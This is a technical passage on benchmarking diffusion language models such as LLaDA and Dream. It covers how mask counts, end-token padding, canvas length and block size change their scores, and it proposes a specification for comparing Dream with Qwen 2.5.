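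Distraction by irrelevant text doesn't seem to be a general weakness of masked diffusion models. When Dai and colleagues gave several models one relevant document and a growing number of unrelated ones, accuracy fell less for masked diffusion models than for autoregressive ones. Retrieved passages also helped the diffusion models more, raising average scores on five question sets by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. LLaDA can evidently find the relevant part of a long input, so the problem in the extra-mask test more likely comes from the masks than from irrelevant text.

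### Why Dream loses less

Piskorz and colleagues suspect that masks are less central to Dream than to LLaDA, because Dream started from the weights of Qwen 2.5, which was trained without masks. LLaDA was trained only on text containing masks.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA predicts a missing token at that token's own position, while Dream, which was adapted from an autoregressive model, predicts each token from the position before it. After "Answer: [", LLaDA therefore computes the letter at a mask, and Dream computes it at the opening bracket, a visible token that follows the whole prompt. Masks tend to draw on each other, and this difference may protect Dream from that effect, although nobody has shown that it does.

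Dream responds strongly to masks, as measured by both attention and gradients, but still answers mostly correctly. Rulli and colleagues found that its most-attended position often starts at the rightmost mask and moves left as the model fills in the text. LLaDA's most-attended positions tend to be punctuation, spaces and end tokens. If attention to masks simply lowered accuracy, we would expect Dream to lose more accuracy than LLaDA.

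Comparing these two models can't settle the matter, because they differ in training data as well as starting weights, and their developers haven't published all the details. A fair test would train two diffusion models on the same texts, one from scratch and one from autoregressive weights, and give both the same prompts with increasing numbers of masks.

### When extra masks help

Masks that a model hasn't yet filled can also improve its answer. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) trained small diffusion models on logic puzzles and compared an ordinary version with one that blocked information from passing between masks. The ordinary version solved 80.2% of Sudoku puzzles, and the other solved 68.1%. On puzzles that involve using clues to match people to their attributes, the scores were 96.9% and 71.5%, respectively.

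Extra mask tokens probably help mainly when they stand for unknowns that bear on the answer. In Sudoku, the number in one empty cell depends on the numbers in the others, so it helps to work on all of them together. The spare positions after a one-letter answer, however, will hold only a bracket and end-of-text tokens, which don't help determine whether the answer is A or B.

The effect of extra mask tokens also depends on training. He and colleagues also built left-to-right models with extra positions after the next token. When the models were trained to predict the right tokens at those positions, the quality of large Sudoku boards improved as the number of positions grew. When the positions took part in the computation but had no training target, quality got worse. This shows that extra positions can do harm when a model hasn't learned to use them, though LLaDA isn't a direct parallel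 because it does learn to predict tokens at its masks.

A single-mask test can therefore underestimate a diffusion model on problems with several connected unknowns, much as a one-token limit underestimates a model that would normally write out its reasoning. This is less of a worry for Piskorz and colleagues' word tasks, which have one unknown.

### How far the finding extends

The evidence for large losses comes from LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE, with Dream as a partial exception. Piskorz and colleagues ran most of these tests on copies of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight. They checked the effect of compression on one task and found no significant difference. They also found that filling in the masks over many steps, or training LLaDA to ignore them, recovers much of the lost accuracy, so the architecture doesn't make the loss unavoidable.

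According to Kuleshov and colleagues, the newer model Nemotron Diffusion started from autoregressive weights, as Dream did, and its blocks of 16 positions leave at most 15 extra masks around a one-token answer. If Dream tolerates extra masks because it started from autoregressive weights, models like Nemotron Diffusion should lose little accuracy.

Google's Gemma Diffusion would be more revealing to test because it starts from random tokens instead of masks. Piskorz and colleagues propose testing models of this type. If extra random tokens left the model's accuracy unchanged, masks would be the problem. If they lowered it as much as masks lower LLaDA's, the cause would more likely be having to predict many unknown positions at once.

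## Whether the number of masks can be controlled

A tester can give a diffusion model any number of masks, but the model may use that number as a hint about how long its answer should be, and an autoregressive model never gets this hint.

### How masks can signal length

The link between masks and length probably comes from instruction training, in which LLaDA's developers padded short responses with end tokens. Suppose a batch has responses of 20, 80 and 200 tokens, all padded to 200. At position 150, only the longest response still has text, so the correct prediction is an end token for the other two. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rainbow Padding* that padding does no harm in an autoregressive model, because training ignores the padding. A diffusion model, however, learns to predict it along with the text.

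In *VoidPadding*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA's base version on padded responses, then masked the whole response and recorded the probability of an end token at each position. This probability closely matched the share of training responses that had already ended by that position.

The model's estimate of length also depends on the prompt, as Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*. They read it from LLaDA's first call, before the model had filled any masks. If φᵢ is the probability of an end token at position i, they estimate the chance that the response has ended by position n as

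1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₙ).

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 at the first three positions, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.91. The method removes every mask after the position where this chance reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, this cut the canvas from 1,280 positions to about 135 on average and raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.6%. Accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.6% on GSM8K and rose from 45.9% to 48.5% on HumanEval, but neither change was statistically significant. The spare masks therefore measurably reduced accuracy on the task with the longest canvas, though the shorter canvas also meant fewer steps.

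A canvas can also be too short. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LLaDA scored 60.2% on GSM8K with 64 positions and 73.4% with *ρ-EOS* (2026), a method that lengthens or shortens the canvas according to how strongly the model predicts end tokens.

### The dip on GSM8K

Piskorz and colleagues suspect that this kind of training also affects answers given in a single step. They tested LLaDA and LLaDA-MoE on GSM8K, giving each model the question and the worked solution up to the final answer. The model only had to produce that answer, which was at most nine tokens long, and it filled every mask in one call.

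Accuracy varied with the number of masks, especially for the instruction-trained versions. It dipped at about 25 to 30 masks rather than falling steadily as it had in the letter tests. The downward trend was clearer on the longest tenth of the questions.

The team attributes this to padding, which means the model never trains with fewer masks than the response needs. If it has learned to produce a short answer from a few masks and written reasoning from many, 25 to 30 masks might not indicate which to produce. The team calls this speculative, because LLaDA's developers haven't published the lengths of the responses they trained on.

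The team could extract a whole number from the output at every mask count, and the models never continued the working instead of answering. This fits the explanation poorly, because if the masks had made further reasoning more likely, some outputs should have begun with it. Padding also cannot explain the 23 points that LLaDA's base version lost in the letter tests, because that version had no instruction training.

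A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, once with end-token padding and once without, and then vary the number of masks in a one-step test.

### When end tokens take over the canvas

Researchers have run a similar experiment for longer answers, where the effect of padding is much clearer. Kim and colleagues give an example in which LLaDA has to write a Python function for factorials. It writes a working one when given 128 positions, but when given 1,024 it writes "Sure," and fills the rest with end tokens.

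The trouble starts when LLaDA fills its most confident positions first and so places end tokens at the far end of the canvas too early. These then make end tokens more likely at earlier positions. Liu and colleagues work out how far this spreads in an idealised model. Let F(i) be the share of training responses that have ended before position i. At first, the most probable token is an end token wherever F is above 0.5. Once those positions are full, the probability of an end token at an earlier position i becomes

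F(i) / F(r),

where r is the first position already filled with an end token. If F(r) is 0.5, this ratio is above one half wherever F(i) is above 0.25. After those positions fill up, the same argument lowers the limit to about 0.125, and so on towards the beginning of the answer.

LLaDA scored 28.4% on GSM8K when it could fill a 512-position canvas in any order. It scored 70.7% when end tokens were banned and only its first answer was counted, because it often repeated itself. The model could evidently solve many of the problems on which it had been ending its answers too early.

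Kim and colleagues showed that padding causes the failure. They trained two copies of LLaDA's base version on the same data, one with ordinary padding and one with a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. Both then filled a canvas of 1,024 positions, either in any order or as 16 blocks from left to right.

| Padding in training | Order of filling | GSM8K | MATH | Average length of MATH response |
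|---|---|---|---|---|
| End tokens | Any | 40.2% | 0.9% | 1.4 tokens |
| End tokens | 16 blocks | 76.5% | 25.7% | 305.4 tokens |
| Seven padding tokens | Any | 79.6% | 34.3% | 285.7 tokens |
| Seven padding tokens | 16 blocks | 78.0% | 34.3% | 284.4 tokens |

In a comparison with an autoregressive model, the ordinary version could score 0.9% or 25.7% on MATH, depending on the order in which it fills positions. However, this failure can occur only over several steps, because end tokens have to be in place before they can influence other positions. It therefore can't explain why masks lower accuracy when the model makes all its predictions at once.

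### Giving the exact number of masks

The simplest way to control the number of masks is to give the model one mask for each token in the answer. This is fair for one-token answers.

For longer answers, the number of masks reveals the length, as in the example of Kampala and Nairobi. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which eight are one token long, seven are two and five are three. If every answer is equally likely to be correct, guessing at random is right 5% of the time, but guessing only among answers of the correct length is right 15% of the time. In general, revealing the length multiplies the accuracy of random guessing by the number of different lengths.

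Giving every question the same number of masks avoids this but brings back the spare masks. It also doesn't give two diffusion models the same room for an answer if their tokenisers differ. *Training-Free Character-Length Control in Summarization with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed number of tokens doesn't fix the number of characters, because tokens vary in length. A long name might fit in eight masks in one model and be cut off in another. The tester therefore has to check that every correct answer fits in both.

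### Filling the masks in steps

Piskorz and colleagues also let LLaDA fill the masks over 40 steps, which is closer to how people use the model. This recovered the accuracy lost to extra masks. Filling the positions with the highest-confidence predictions first worked better than filling them in random order, especially when there were many masks.

A likely reason is that the spare positions soon stop being masks. In the control with dots, ordinary tokens after the answer harmed LLaDA much less than masks did. If the model fills the easy positions after the answer first, it can choose the answer letter with few masks left.

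Forty steps take 40 calls to the model, while an autoregressive model needs one call to write a single letter. The difference can be far larger on long answers. In a comparison by Bertolani and colleagues, LLaDA used about 1,300 times as many arithmetic operations as Qwen3-8B to generate GSM8K answers. Fast-dLLM, a diffusion model that works in blocks, used less than twice as many as Qwen3-8B.

Stepwise filling also requires the tester to choose an order, and the best order for a short answer can be the worst for a long one. Filling the positions where the model is most confident first helps in the letter test, where an early end token is correct because the answer is short. On GSM8K, the same rule can place end tokens where the working should go.

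A few steps are not enough to remove the problem. With two, four or six steps and a random order, LLaDA's accuracy still fell as the number of masks grew. The team measured the loss as

(highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) / highest accuracy,

taken over the different numbers of masks. It was 15.5% for the base version and 27.5% for the instruction-trained one. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% accuracy to 67.6% counts as 15.5%.

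### Training a model to ignore extra masks

The team's other remedy was to train LLaDA to make the same predictions whatever the number of masks. They took a prompt and its correct answer, and masked each answer token with probability p. They then made two copies, which differed only in how many extra masks followed the answer. The training minimises what they call the mask-agnostic loss:

L = α × L_CE + β × L_TV,

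where α and β set the weight of each part.

The cross-entropy term, L_CE, penalises wrong answers. If n answer tokens are masked, it is

L_CE = −(1 / 2pn) × Σ log p(correct token),

where the sum runs over the masked answer positions in both copies. It is small when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability in both. The factor 1/p is the extra weight that masked diffusion training usually gives to examples with few masked tokens.

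The total variation term, L_TV, penalises differences between the two copies:

L_TV = (p / n) × Σ TV(P₁, P₂).

Here P₁ and P₂ are the model's probabilities at the same answer position in the two copies. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. The factor p gives this term more weight when most of the answer is masked, because the model then has little nearby text to keep its predictions stable.

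Suppose the correct answer is A. With one extra mask, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With 50 extra masks, it gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The total variation distance is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, and the cross-entropy term, the average of −log p(A), is 0.71. The loss needs the cross-entropy term to reward the correct answer, because the distance would be zero whenever the model gave the same probabilities in both copies, even if B had the highest.

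The team trained LLaDA this way for about 1,200 steps on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy in the letter tests then depended much less on the number of masks. With two to six steps, the relative loss fell from 15.5% to 7.9% for the base version and from 27.5% to 17.0% for the instruction-trained version.

Training with cross-entropy alone did not have a similar effect, even though the model saw varying numbers of masks. This suggests that training with extra masks isn't enough, and that the training has to penalise changes in the predictions. The evidence is weaker for the base version, because the team used a learning rate ten times lower for cross-entropy alone. For the instruction-trained version, cross-entropy alone had the higher learning rate.

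Training LLaDA for invariance on OpenOrca made its GSM8K score steadier but lower, and the team thinks OpenOrca may have weakened its mathematics. Training on GSM8K's own training questions instead made the score both steadier and higher. The instruction-trained version also lost a little accuracy in the letter tests. The training made no significant difference to how well the models restored ordinary text with most of its tokens masked.

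The larger difficulty for a tester is that retraining changes the model. A score for the retrained LLaDA doesn't apply to the LLaDA that people can download, and for a fair comparison the tester would have to give the autoregressive model the same extra training. The method is better suited to developers, or to experiments on why masks do harm.

Two methods that change the padding also do not train a model to give the same answer with any number of masks. Liu and colleagues used a separate padding token and kept the end token for real endings. On GSM8K, LLaDA then scored about 78% whether it filled its 512 positions in blocks of 64 or all together. But with only 64 positions, it scored 52.8%, less than the original model's 60.2%. *BackPlay* (2026) keeps end tokens as padding but masks only the first 16 after each response, so the model has fewer of them to predict.

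### Reporting a range of mask counts

A tester can leave the model unchanged and report how its score varies with the number of masks. Piskorz and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report state the number of masks, which they say earlier papers often left out. They also recommend routinely testing several numbers of masks on tasks that require a model to use a long context.

Reporting scores for a range of mask counts shows whether a result depends on the number of masks. If a diffusion model leads by ten points with one mask and by eight with 100, the number of masks has little effect on the comparison. If the model leads with one mask but trails with 100, a single score would hide that change.

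The tester still has to choose the setting for the main score in advance. Picking the best one afterwards favours the diffusion model, just as picking its best filling order does. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with any number of masks, and the tester tries eight settings on 500 questions each. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the best of the eight would be nearly three points too high on average if the errors were independent. The excess is smaller when all eight runs use the same questions, because their errors are similar. Choosing the setting on a separate set of questions removes this bias.

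### Canvases of random tokens

Uniform diffusion models start from random tokens and have no masks to count, but they still need a canvas. In *Sumi 墨*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter uniform diffusion model from scratch. They distinguish the canvas length, which in their setup includes the prompt, from the generation length, the number of positions where the model may write. Everything after those positions stays random.

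Sumi's evaluation uses a canvas of 2,048 positions for every benchmark, because the model did best at that length and worse on much shorter or longer canvases. The generation length varies by task, from 64 positions for GSM8K to 512 for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A report that gave only one of these lengths would be incomplete.

To test the effect of canvas length, the team generated answers to 30 questions from each of four tasks and measured their fluency by their perplexity under another language model. On GSM8K, Sumi wrote nearly random text when the canvas was outside the training range of 1,184 to 4,864 tokens. On the other three tasks, fluency declined mainly on short canvases and stayed stable on long ones.

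Changing the type of noise therefore doesn't stop the size of the canvas from affecting a diffusion model's output. But Sumi's problem seems different from LLaDA's. LLaDA lost accuracy as the tester added masks, while Sumi did worst with too few positions, probably because it had never trained on short texts. The Sumi result also comes from a small sample and measures fluency rather than accuracy. A test with extra random tokens after the answer would be as useful for Sumi as for Gemma Diffusion. The tester should repeat it with different random tokens, since the choice of tokens might affect the answer.

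### Steps, lengths and blocks under one protocol

Published scores for diffusion models are hard to compare because studies use different settings. Rossi and colleagues reported that LLaDA scored 56.2% on GSM8K with the full canvas, while Liu and colleagues reported 76.8% with a longer canvas and blocks of 64. Prompts and scoring rules may also differ, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the difference is due to the canvas.

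Bertolani and colleagues tested their models under a unified protocol and varied one setting at a time where they could. When LLaDA and Dream filled one position per step, longer canvases improved results in mathematics and code up to 256 to 512 positions. Beyond that, the gains stopped or reversed, except that Dream kept improving on HumanEval. In translation, both models got worse almost throughout as the canvas grew. More steps at a fixed length of 1,024 improved mathematics and code, so the team attributes the decline to length rather than the number of steps.

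In the same study, varying the block size from 8 to 128 positions barely changed the scores of LLaDA, its successor LLaDA 1.5, and Fast-dLLM, except on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The ranking of the three models didn't change.

Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They ran eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that, among models of similar size, those with smaller blocks did better. OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion reached its highest accuracy with blocks of four, filling one position at a time. But each model ran with its own best default settings, and the models with small blocks also differed in their training, so the pattern doesn't show that shrinking a given model's blocks would raise its score.

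Liu and colleagues varied the block size within a model, going beyond the sizes that Bertolani and colleagues tested. The canvas had 512 positions throughout.

| Model | Benchmark | Blocks of 64 | Blocks of 128 | One block of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | GSM8K | 76.8% | 71.0% | 28.4% |
| LLaDA | HumanEval | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| Dream | GSM8K | 73.4% | 33.9% | 46.7% |
| Dream | HumanEval | 62.8% | 60.4% | 18.9% |

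Block size can therefore have a large effect, depending on the model and the task. LLaDA collapses on GSM8K with a block much larger than any Bertolani and colleagues tried, and they left Dream out of that experiment.

A model that gives steady one-letter answers can still be very sensitive to its settings when it writes at length, so relying on one kind of test is risky. Dream lost only 6 to 8 points when Piskorz and colleagues added about 20 masks to a one-step test, but here its GSM8K score falls by more than half when the block size increases from 64 to 128.

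Bertolani and colleagues' main table favours the diffusion models because it gives each model's best score over the settings they tried, and the Qwen3 models had no steps or blocks to adjust.

### What the newest models disclose

Developers now publish more of these settings. The Hugging Face model card for Google's Gemma Diffusion (released as DiffusionGemma), *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, gives a canvas length of 256. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* lists the settings behind the benchmark scores: at most 48 steps, a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and uncertainty limits that control the filling and stop it early. Google recommends the same number of steps and temperatures, and says the process usually stops early, after 12 to 16 steps.

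According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model starts from a random canvas, samples candidate tokens at each step, and takes the most probable token at each position only at the end. These settings are therefore not equivalent to greedy decoding, and two runs can give different answers. To account for this, *One Block Ahead* (2026) averages scores over three random seeds for each of 4,736 questions.

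Testers may also want to change the published canvas for speed. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma produced an average of 84.9 tokens per second with blocks of 128 positions and 149.2 with blocks of 512. LLaDA 2.1 mini was fastest with blocks of 96 and slower with 128. If each model runs at its fastest setting, differences in their accuracy may partly reflect their different block sizes.

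### A specification for one comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether Dream uses examples scattered through a prompt better than Qwen 2.5, the autoregressive model it started from. The questions could be the three-option word tasks that Piskorz and colleagues designed, with the following specification:

| Part of the test | What to do |
|---|---|
| Fix: questions | Give both models the same 1,000 questions and examples, in the same order, with the right answers spread evenly over A, B and C |
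| Fix: tokens | Check in the full prompt that each letter is one token for both models and doesn't merge with the bracket |
| Fix: decoding | Use greedy decoding and the same number format, and count any output other than the right letter as wrong |
| Fix: main setting | Give Dream one mask, followed by the closing bracket and full stop |
| Vary: masks | Replace the bracket and full stop with further masks, for totals of 2, 8, 32 and 128 |
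| Vary: position of masks | Repeat the larger totals with the spare masks after the closing bracket |
| Vary: steps | Run the 128-mask version in one step and in 40, with the most confident positions first |
| Report: scores | Give the accuracy and the mean probability of the right letter for every setting |
| Report: errors | Count wrong letters separately from outputs that aren't letters |
| Report: cost | Give the number of calls per question, the model versions and the exact prompts |

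Qwen needs only one run because none of the varied settings applies to it. Moving the spare masks behind the bracket and counting the two kinds of error separately help explain any loss the masks cause.

Because both models answer the same questions, the tester should compare them question by question. Suppose only Dream is right on 120 questions and only Qwen on 80. Dream then leads by four points, with a standard error of

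√(120 + 80 − 40²/1000) / 1000 = 0.014,

or 1.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the lead is probably real.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Setting for Dream | Qwen 2.5 | Dream | Dream's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask and a closing bracket | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| 32 masks, one step | 70% | 69% | −1 point |
| 128 masks, one step | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
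| 128 masks, 40 steps | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

The tester could then say that Dream uses the examples better than Qwen when Dream has no spare masks, and probably also when it has 40 steps to fill them. The results would not support this claim when Dream fills a long canvas in one step, where it would be fastest.
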